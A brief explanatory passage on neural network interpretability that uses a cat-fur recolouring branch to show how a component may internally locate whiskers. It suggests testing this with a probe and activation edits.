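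A branch may also represent things that its component doesn't appear to show. A branch that colours a cat's fur orange has to leave the whiskers white, so it may need to locate them, even though people would name its component "hue". If a probe like Béna and Goodman's could locate the whiskers from the branch's internal activity, experimenters could alter that activity to encode a different location and see whether the original whiskers turned orange.
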